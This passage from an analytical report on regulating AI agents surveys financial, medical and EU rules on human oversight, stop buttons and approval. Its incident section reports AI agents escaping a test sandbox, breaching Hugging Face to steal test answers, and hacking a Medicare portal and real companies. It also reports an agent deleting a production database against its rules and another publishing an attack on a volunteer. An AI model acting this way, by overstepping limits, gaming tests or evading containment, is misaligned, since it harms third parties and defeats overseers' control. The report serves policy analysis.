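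These duties apply before anything goes wrong, and they do not depend on who or what makes a change. If the agent can cancel the only backup service without approval, the insurer's controls are already inadequate, even if the agent never does it. This holds even though no consequential decision is involved and the law contains no special rules for AI agents, so premise 3 is false, at least for this insurer.

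US securities law contains an even more specific control. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to reject certain orders automatically before they reach the market. These include orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

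On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The loss showed what can happen without adequate operational risk controls. The SEC's October 2013 order describes how it happened.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that Knight had not used since 2003. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, but never checked whether the old function would still stop when it should. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code.

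When the market opened, the eighth server received the signal and started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. The system made around four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Staff did not know what was wrong, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

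The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5. It found that the account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but that the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The rule had been in force for about a year but did not prevent the loss, because it depends on firms complying with it.

Knight's software used no AI, made no faulty prediction and assessed nobody. It also would not count as a "model" under the 2026 guidance, which excludes rule-based software. A limit outside the program could have stopped it without depending on an understanding of the program. Such a limit would work equally well on an AI agent, since the broker only has to refuse orders above a certain value, not predict what the agent will try to buy. This is a large advantage over validation, which requires some idea of what the system should produce.

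Its weakness is that it depends on someone being able to measure the harm. Money and shares can be counted, so a firm can write a rule that blocks any order above $2 million. A bank has no similar number that its computers could use to detect that an agent's email to a customer is misleading, or that a file the agent is about to delete is the last copy.

### The OCC's framework for AI agents

In November 2026 the OCC returned to the subject it had left out in April. *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a supervisory framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI. An executive order of September 2026 had adopted "Super Intelligence" as the federal government's name for AI in general, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. In the framework, the term covers everything that "artificial intelligence"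 covered before, including customer-service chatbots, along with the technology's promise and potential.

The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance still covers other models. It tells examiners to look at how AI changes the risks banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk.

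Its most important suggestion is to rank the risk of AI systems by the potential consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much power to act the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

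A simple program that acts without review can pose more risk than an advanced model whose output staff must check. For example, a bank might let a basic program pay any supplier's invoice that matches an order number in its records. A fraudster who learned some order numbers could collect money repeatedly. If an advanced language model wrote a memo full of errors, a member of staff would have to read and act on it before it cost the bank anything. The April guidance instead linked a model's inherent risk to its complexity. It excluded the payment program because it follows fixed rules and the language model because it is generative.

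Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law-firm note, says that under the framework a bank may record, before deployment, what a system is and is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach and what actions it can take. The factors for ranking the system's risk include how easily its actions can be reversed and how wide its permissions are. This partly answers Nair's objection to Colorado's human review, because a bank that considers reversibility beforehand can require a person's approval for actions it could not undo.

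The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. The choice between them depends partly on volume. If an agent handled 50,000 refunds a day, approving them at 30 seconds each would take more than 400 hours of staff time a day. A bank might reasonably require human approval for large refunds and let the agent pay small ones, with someone watching who can stop it when the daily total looks wrong.

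Morrison Foerster also point out some features that are unusual in AI rules. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which suits an agent that is right 99.9% of the time but occasionally empties an account. Banks may treat an agent's permissions and its access to other tools as part of what a hacker could attack. Plans for recovering from failures may include outside agents that deal with the bank through its normal channels, so they could cover a customer's own AI assistant, which the bank neither built nor chose.

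PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd, of the law firm Polsinelli, urged banks to review what their AI tools may do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. He emphasised agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

Yet the framework, like the April guidance, creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC writes that controls "could" become stricter as the consequences grow, and that some uses "may" warrant more oversight. Banks will probably pay attention anyway, because they now know what examiners are likely to ask about. But if a bank gives an agent excessive permissions, the examiner would have to rely on the general duty of safe and sound operation rather than the framework. The framework also depends heavily on good documentation, which is in some tension with the OCC's instruction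 to its examiners to worry less about documentation.

The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI in September. US regulators were also asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

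Opinions differ on whether questions of this kind are enough. In September, before the OCC's framework came out, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use. A group of state attorneys general wanted more. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach.

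### Sarah Breeden on the limits of human approval

British regulators have mostly preferred rules that do not mention any particular technology. A bank is responsible for its payments whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent makes them. This avoids having to define AI, and existing rules cover new systems from the day a bank starts using them.

In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Breeden also thought that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden said that regulators must keep asking whether the current frameworks are sufficient and that better ones "may be needed", but did not say that the current ones have failed.

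Breeden gave shopping as one example. So far people have mostly used AI agents for recommendations and made the purchases themselves, but technology and payment companies are working to automate the purchase too. A customer could then tell an agent to "refill my fridge". If the agent spends £300 on cheese, it is unclear whether the customer authorised the payment, because they agreed to a goal and never saw the individual purchases. Breeden's questions for regulators included how customers consent to multiple transactions, how disputes are settled and who is liable for mistakes. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

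This problem would remain even if the bank's systems worked perfectly. The bank received a valid instruction and carried it out. Neither validation nor a limit on failed payments would help much, because it is unclear what the customer had agreed to.

Trading is the other example. Breeden noted that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Rule 15c3-5 limits what each broker can do, but many agents might react the same way at the same time while every broker stayed within its limits. Breeden therefore raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

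The speech and the OCC's framework have more in common than first appears, because both start from the premise that people cannot approve every action. The OCC's framework reserves human approval for the actions with the worst consequences. Breeden is also concerned about customers' agents and markets as a whole, where no single bank's controls would be enough and somebody would have to write rules that bind several parties at once. Singapore's government has already published a governance framework specifically for agents.

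Breeden gave similar attention to recovery, and raised the possibility of requiring key firms to have completely separate backup systems or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. Another idea was that one institution might take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as banks in Ukraine have arranged to do since 2022. These measures work whatever caused the failure, so they would help after an agent's mistake as well as an ordinary cyberattack. But they are most useful for services that a firm can restore, and would not bring back money that an agent had sent to a criminal.

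### A different line in medicine

American medical law treats human review almost the opposite way from the OCC's framework. A 2016 statute exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published studies, and support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

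A program that warns a doctor about combining two drugs and shows the studies behind the warning could be exempt from device regulation. A program that reads a scan is a device even if a doctor checks every result. A program that adjusts an insulin pump by itself is also a device, since no professional reviews the dose first. The OCC treats human oversight as one factor in how closely to control a system, whereas under the FDA's rules software can fall outside device regulation if a professional can check its reasoning.

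The FDA's test handles software that acts on its own fairly well, because software that treats a patient without a doctor cannot qualify for the exemption. But the test relies on what the maker intends the software to do and on the professional checking its recommendations. A tired doctor may accept the 200th recommendation of the day without reading the reasons, and the software will still be exempt if its design allowed a proper review.

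### Whom sectoral rules protect

Sectoral rules apply to firms based on their industry. DORA requires the Paris insurer to protect its backups, but a furniture retailer that gives the same agent the same instruction has no financial supervisor and no such duty under it. Data protection law would do little to protect the retailer's product designs or delivery schedules, even if a hundred small suppliers depended on them.

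The rules also differ in whose losses they address. Guidance on model risk is mainly about the bank's own finances. When a model wrongly refuses a good borrower, the bank loses a little profit, but the borrower may be unable to buy a house. The validation described above would not reveal the error, because the bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Fair-lending law and rules such as Colorado's exist partly for that reason. Operational rules protect customers better, because customers suffer when payments stop or records disappear, and Rule 15c3-5 also protects other traders.

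Sectoral rules give less protection to people with no connection to the firm. If a bank's agent broke into the computers of a company that had never dealt with the bank, supervisors would judge the incident mostly by its effect on the bank, and a large bank could easily survive an incident that ruined the other company.

These rules also have limited reach over the developers of general-purpose models. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank the underlying code, data or methods. A large bank can negotiate for better access, but a small one usually accepts the standard contract. DORA goes further by letting European authorities oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Even for listed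 companies, the authorities focus on the risk that their services create for financial firms, but a model can also endanger many people who are not customers of those firms.

Anand and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The rules described here did not apply, because neither company is a bank, an insurer or a broker. No financial supervisor had asked OpenAI who could shut its agents down, and none of the rules would have required a limit on what those agents could access.

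## Actions that are not decisions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without refusing anyone a loan, a job or a home. The breach seems to support premise 2, that some serious harms arise without a decision of a listed kind. An obvious objection is that the agents chose what to do at every step, and choosing is deciding, so "action" might be just another word for "decision".

People who record AI incidents do describe agents' actions as decisions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American software startup. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that monitors AI incidents, blamed the agent's "autonomous decision" in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The phrase is correct in ordinary English, because the agent ran that command when it could have run others. But the deletion was not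 a decision in Bygrave's legal sense, because the agent adopted no stance towards any person.

The difference matters because of the duties that follow from a decision. Suppose a legislature declared every choice an agent makes to be a regulated decision. A company whose agent takes 2,000 steps a day would owe 2,000 notices and explanations a day, mostly about things like opening a file, and often there would be nobody to send them to. Rights to notice, explanation and appeal work because a decision in the legal sense normally has four features that an agent's steps often lack:

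- **An affected person.** A landlord knows which tenant the score was about. When an agent deletes a folder, even the company may not know who will miss it.
- **A moment of review.** A loan application can wait on an officer's desk for a day. An agent usually moves straight to its next step, which builds on the last one.
- **A recorded outcome.** A refusal is one result with a date, and the lender can explain it. An agent leaves a log of commands, and someone has to work out from the log what happened.
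- **A way to appeal.** An appeal asks an organisation to decide again. Nobody can reconsider an email that the recipient has already read.

Some of these features exist only because the law requires them. Few landlords would offer a review of a tenant's score if Colorado didn't make them. Legislators could likewise require companies to build pauses and records into their agents' work, so regulation is still possible where these features are missing. But while they are missing, relabelling actions as decisions would achieve little by itself.

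### Three patterns of harm

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. Suppose a man asks an agent to find out what it can about his former partner. The agent reads three public pages, which contain a running club's results, the caption of an office photograph and a school's list of parent volunteers. Together, they show where she is at most hours of the week. A reviewer who checked the steps one at a time would probably approve them all.

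*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a state-linked group had used Claude in a large cyberattack on critical industries. The individual tasks looked harmless, and Claude lacked the context that connected them.

Other harms come from a single irreversible step, such as deleting the last copy of a file, paying a criminal or publishing a secret. Even a very low error rate then becomes a problem if the agent works fast enough. If one action in 10,000 is a disastrous mistake and the mistakes are independent, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day has an 18% chance of making at least one on any given day (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) and a 63% chance over a five-day week. An employee with the same error rate who took 20 such actions a day would take about 500 working days, or roughly two years,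 to reach the same 63%.

Whether an action can be undone depends on its circumstances as well as on the action itself. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, so that the show could not air. If a separate backup had existed, the same command would have set the producers back an afternoon.

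The third pattern involves many agents acting alike. Suppose that each of 50 fund managers sells a certain bond in one week out of 20, for reasons of their own. The chance that ten or more of them sell in the same week is about 1 in 6,300. If they all rely on the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance that all 50 sell in a given week is 1 in 20. The bond's price could then collapse, even though each manager still sells as often as before and someone who examined one manager's record would find nothing wrong.

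Central banks are studying this possibility. In *Project Logos* (2026), which is still running, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Under controlled conditions, the partners will compare how these agents and managers that follow fixed rules interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. They want to know which conditions make the agents' choices more or less alike. Researchers writing for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, have tried a simpler experiment, a game in which several independent AI agents act as investors and decide whether to withdraw from a fund.

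The BIS reasonably calls these portfolio choices "decisions", but they are decisions about assets, not about people who have applied for something. A saver who loses money when the market falls therefore has no refusal to contest.

Agents can also cause harm by reacting to each other, even if they run on different models. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention German petrol stations, where prices rose after pricing algorithms started responding to one another without any explicit agreement. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems helped cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes, though most of the loss was recovered the same day. These examples show that the mechanism is real, but neither involved a modern AI agent, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents will trigger it.

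### What happened in 2026

Three of the year's best-known incidents began in AI developers' own tests or internal work. The PocketOS deletion happened in ordinary commercial use.

**Hugging Face.** In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such tasks. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into the company's systems and took the answers from its live database. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) relays findings from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that about 1,200 agents had collaborated on a message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

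Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models users download. However, it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their own access tokens. OpenAI later found that the models behind the breach had also used accounts on four other services. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

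Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had contained the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

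OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a technical report on 26 August. It could have known of the problem much earlier. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

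On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

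Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents from the Australian parliament to trace who knew what and when. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office first heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

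In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, sending its email 83 days after the breach and about a month after recording it. But the government also took nine days, so even a prompt warning from OpenAI might not have reached the right people promptly.

**Gemini.** In May an outside testing firm called Irregular gave Google's Gemini model a hacking exercise. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini got into three real companies' systems and stopped once it recognised that they were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns,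 2026) adds that it reportedly took no information. In late July, Irregular told the AI labs concerned. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, and says it contacted the three companies.

PocketOS is a startup that makes software car rental companies use to run their businesses. In April, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The OECD attributes this to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. Information Age reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had no permission to do it. The service was down for 30 hours, which disrupted the rental companies as well as PocketOS. Wicho (2026) notes in *Cruce de cables* that the lost data was eventually recovered.

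PocketOS could hardly overlook a 30-hour outage. The other three incidents were easier to miss:

| | Breach | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | May | Late July | Unclear | September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | Late September |
| Hugging Face | July | Warning signs from late May | July, from its own monitoring | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |

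A rejected borrower knows about the rejection, but Services Australia did not know for almost three months that it had anything to complain about. It found out only because OpenAI had searched its own records. An appeal does not help people who don't know they have grounds for one. They need the developer to tell them, but Constantin doubts that the EU's rules covered the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

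### The four questions applied

None of the four incidents counts as a regulated decision, which must concern a person, fall within a listed domain, have a serious effect and be influenced by the system.

At Hugging Face, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They may have used other people's credentials, but they did not evaluate those people, and no decision about anyone depended on what they found. Similarly, the victims in the Gemini case were companies, and no list of regulated uses includes an exercise in retrieving information.

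The Medicare breach is closer in subject to the statutes that list health care as a domain, but those statutes cover a person's access to care. The agent was collecting spending figures, and nobody's treatment or insurance changed as a result.

The PocketOS case is harder. A customer whose booking disappeared would be an identifiable person, and the loss might have ruined their holiday. But car rental isn't a listed domain, and the agent had not judged the customer.

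A different domain would not bring the case under most of the definitions. Suppose the same agent had deleted the records of an office that pays housing benefit, and 3,000 tenants missed their rent. The tenants would be identifiable, housing support would be a listed domain or close to one, and the effect on them could be as bad as a wrongful refusal. Yet the agent would have produced no score, ranking or recommendation about any of them. Most of the definitions would exclude the case because there was no judgement about the tenants for the system to influence. Colorado's reference to an "action" might cover it, but only if the agent counted as decision-making technology.

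An agent can single someone out without making a decision about them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent that offered a contribution to a software project in February 2026. When a volunteer rejected the contribution, the agent wrote and published an attack on the volunteer. The volunteer's rejection is the only part of this incident that is recognisable in law as a decision.

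Harm clearly happens without a regulated decision, but it is less certain that the harm is serious. Nobody found that patient data had been taken in Australia, Google's model reportedly took nothing, and PocketOS recovered its data. The largest loss described so far, the $460 million at Knight Capital, involved no AI. Gardhouse and Oueslati also report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025, causing a more damaging but still temporary harm, a 13-hour regional outage at the company's cloud business.

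Booth argues that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, though this is a prediction. The damage stayed small because Hugging Face had good monitoring, Gemini stopped on its own, and the agent in Australia was looking for spending figures. These reasons are not very reassuring, since no decision-centred rule had required any of them.

### The arithmetic of human approval

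If no one reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, the natural remedy is to have the agent propose each action and a person approve it.

If a person spent 20 seconds reviewing each action, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need about 11 hours of review. To finish in eight hours without a break, the reviewer could spend just over 14 seconds on each action. A company could hire a second reviewer, but it would then be paying two people to watch software that it probably bought to save labour, and the agent would spend much of its day waiting for reviews.

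The review workload grows in an emergency. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 94 hours to read them, or nearly 12 working days. Hugging Face analysed them with AI models in hours. Reviewing events after an attack is also easier than approving actions in advance, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

Twenty seconds is also too short to review the actions that matter. A reviewer may be able to recognise an ordinary refund in that time, but not to find out whether a folder holds the only copy of something. A reviewer who has approved 1,500 harmless actions since the morning also has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Such a reviewer would probably not count as human involvement under California's rules either.

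### The stop button

A person could watch the agent and halt it if something goes wrong, instead of approving actions beforehand. Among other forms of oversight, Article 14 of the AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Gardhouse and Oueslati think stopping an agent is harder than this duty implies. Agents act faster than people can follow, some of their actions can't be undone, and there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new bank. It has cancelled all the old payment instructions and set up half of the new ones when a supervisor presses the stop button. Half the staff then don't get paid, so it might have been safer to let the agent finish.

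They also object that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when real control depends on technical tools such as automated logs and software that detects unusual behaviour. This is only partly fair, because a separate article of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 says that oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could therefore reasonably define a safe state as "finish the current task, then stop". Database engineers have long solved a similar problem by grouping changes into a transaction that either completes or changes nothing. But this works only inside systems the provider or deployer controls, so it can't recall a payment from another company's account.

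The PocketOS incident supports the criticism, because the agent needed only nine seconds and no supervisor could have stopped it in that time. The OpenAI incident complicates it. Weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the breach in July, and the company could have ended the evaluation at any time but didn't. A faster way to stop it would not have helped, because people at the company either missed the warnings or didn't think them serious enough.

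### Approving only what matters

The usual reply is that people need to approve only high-impact actions. The OCC's framework for banks includes the same idea. If 40 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are high-impact, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Five minutes is enough time to open the file, check for a backup and ask a colleague.

Notebookcheck reports that PocketOS's agent deleted everything with one command, which nobody had to confirm. A rule that no agent may delete a live database without a person's approval would probably have prevented this. Such a rule is easy to write and would rarely get in the way.

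But the company has to enforce the rule outside the agent. The PocketOS agent had received written safety rules, and according to Notebookcheck it wrote afterwards that it had broken every one of them. An agent that mistakes a dangerous deletion for a routine task will not ask for permission. The software that carries out its commands must block the deletion until someone approves it.

Replit, a company that sells a coding agent, had drawn a similar conclusion nine months earlier. In July 2025 its agent deleted a user's live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and announced three changes. Replit would automatically separate live databases from development databases, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. None of these changes requires a person to approve each action. Crane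 concluded more broadly from his own case that such failures are inevitable while AI firms connect agents to live systems without checking that the connections are safe.

Selective approval has limits that better engineering will not remove. It depends on sorting actions correctly. If the sorting software misses 5% of the high-impact ones, two a day will go ahead unreviewed. An email that commits the company to a bad contract would be among the easiest to miss.

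Approval also suits only one of the three patterns well, the single irreversible step. It will usually miss a harmful sequence, because no step in the sequence is important enough to send to the reviewer. To catch the agent that is tracking a former partner, a person or a system has to look at the whole task. When 50 funds sell the same bond, each fund's reviewer may approve a sensible sale, since none of them can see the other 49 sales.

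Approval also does not help with an agent that has left the environment where its operator's controls apply. The models that reached Hugging Face were not sending requests to a reviewer. Preventing such harm depends on containment and on someone acting when it starts to fail.

Which actions count as high-impact depends on the agent's job. Cancelling an appointment matters little at a hairdresser's but could be fatal at a hospital. A company that builds an agent for hospitals can therefore list cancellations as high-impact, but a company that sells the same general assistant to both cannot write its list until it knows who the customer is.

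## Systems without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose system is hard to regulate because its developers did not know what people would use it for. A company that sells one assistant to hairdressers and hospitals would have this problem even if the assistant could not act by itself. Autonomy adds a separate difficulty because nobody checks the system's steps beforehand.

A system can be general-purpose or agentic without being both. A program that adjusts an insulin pump acts without anyone approving each change, but it has one job, and its maker can test whether it does that job safely. A chatbot with no access to other software only produces text, but one user may ask it to translate a menu and another to rank 200 job applicants. Only the second use is on the EU's high-risk list. A decision-centred rule depends on which use the chatbot is intended for, and its maker may have had neither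 in mind.

### What follows from an intended purpose

For systems without a fixed purpose, the AI Act relies on what the provider says the system is for. The text published by the European Commission defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it.

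Suppose a firm sells software "to rank applicants for warehouse jobs". That stated purpose places the software in employment, one of the areas the Act lists, and shows that tests should measure how well it ranks warehouse applicants. It also helps to identify "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means predictable use outside the intended purpose, such as ranking applicants for office jobs. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires tests to show that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against measures and thresholds that the provider set beforehand. The Act defines "performance" as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so a system's performance in this sense cannot be measured unless it has one.

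Responsibility also depends on a system's purpose. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 25*, anyone who changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, therefore advises companies to anticipate when a new use will bring new obligations.

That advice is reasonable for task-specific software, which usually has to be rebuilt to take on a new task, but one sentence can change what a general assistant does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. The same article, as carried by CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant,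 Copilot, and an employee does so anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". As the provider, the employer would have to test and document a model it did not build and probably cannot inspect.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, Microsoft would keep more of this burden if, despite the ban, its advertising showed Copilot sorting CVs. But the guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts them, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

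Either way, somebody is responsible for the CVs, but responsibility is less clear for the software-costs agent. Its provider could honestly describe its purpose as "routine office administration" and exclude every listed use in all its materials. When the agent cancels the backups, the high-risk duties never apply because nobody has given it a high-risk purpose.

Legislators recognised part of the problem. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Faroldi's *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) points out that the rules for general-purpose models do not require an intended purpose. However, those rules apply to the model's developer, not to a company that connects the model to its own accounts.

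### Four differences from task-specific AI

Wang and colleagues trace the difficulty to how developers train these models. Unlike a credit model, a language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in text, and the internal representation it builds lets it do many tasks that nobody trained it to do. Another firm can then fine-tune the model (train it further for its own needs) without knowing how the original developer built it.

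They identify four differences that matter for regulation:

1. **The uses have little in common.** A model that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content. If it drafts legal documents, the concerns are invented facts and clients' secrets, and if it writes software, they are security flaws. A rule for the model as a whole has to ignore most of these details.
2. **Evaluation is harder**, because there is no single task to test.
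3. **More areas of law are involved.** Copyright, defamation and weapons control each have their own tests and their own experts. An approach that works for copyright, where courts weigh originality and fair use, may work badly for biological weapons, where governments act before they are certain of the danger.
4. **Responsibility is harder to assign.** Courts usually limit liability to harm that someone could have foreseen, and they do not blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by phone. Product law can separate a faulty part from the machine around it, but fine-tuning changes the part itself.

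Legislators sometimes overlook these differences. According to Wang and colleagues, New Mexico's HB 60 defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" used to produce an output. A bank could list the 20 or so factors in its credit model, but it is hard to see what the equivalent list would be for a chatbot's poem.

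The fourth difference does not excuse the developers of general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues stress that these developers are few, that they control the systems they release, and that firms further down the chain increasingly depend on them.

### Testing without a task

According to Wang and colleagues, good evaluations of task-specific AI are targeted (they measure performance against a defined objective), well scoped (they cover the inputs and uses the system is meant for) and reproducible (independent evaluators get the same result). A bank checking a credit model against past loans can, at least in principle, achieve all three.

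Suppose a provider tried to do the same for the software-costs agent. The obvious target is money saved, but that could give a worse run a better score. One run might save £56,000 a year by cancelling software that nobody needs, while another might save £60,000 by also cancelling a £4,000 backup service. The provider could tell the agent to cancel only unused services, but a design program that nobody has opened for three months may be waste at one company and essential at another, where the only designer is on parental leave. A lender has a record of who repaid, but there is no record of which services past companies should have cancelled.

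The agent's wide scope also makes it hard to test. A credit model receives the same few fields for every applicant, while the agent may read any email, contract or invoice that a company has. Its user may also give it an unrelated task the next day, such as planning an office party. A provider could test the agent on 50 imaginary companies, but the results might mean little for a dental practice that has to keep patients' records for years.

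Even with a target and a set of companies, the results might not be reproducible. The agent may take different steps when given the same instructions twice, and the suppliers it writes to may give different answers. Deployers also reword its instructions and connect new tools. Wang and colleagues note that such changes can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

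Developers therefore often test general abilities, such as reasoning, with standard questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between these scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". A model could answer every exam question about software contracts correctly and still not check which service holds the backups. Wang and colleagues criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 on similar grounds. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, but how much harm a model does depends partly on who uses it and what they connect it to.

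This criticism is strongest against tests meant to show that a model is safe in general. An evaluator can still test whether a model can do one particular dangerous task. OpenAI's hacking test in July had a clear target, but the models went after the answers instead of solving the problems, so a high score would not have measured what the testers wanted to know. A provider can also test whether an agent ever deletes the last copy of a file, even though it cannot define the ideal set of savings.

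### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally decide what to regulate by looking at applications and consequences. This directly challenges premise 4, which holds that the law needs a further trigger. If a model's uses have little in common, a trigger attached to the model has to rely on technical properties such as its size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. A compute threshold could miss a small model used to spread misinformation and cover a large one used to simulate the climate.

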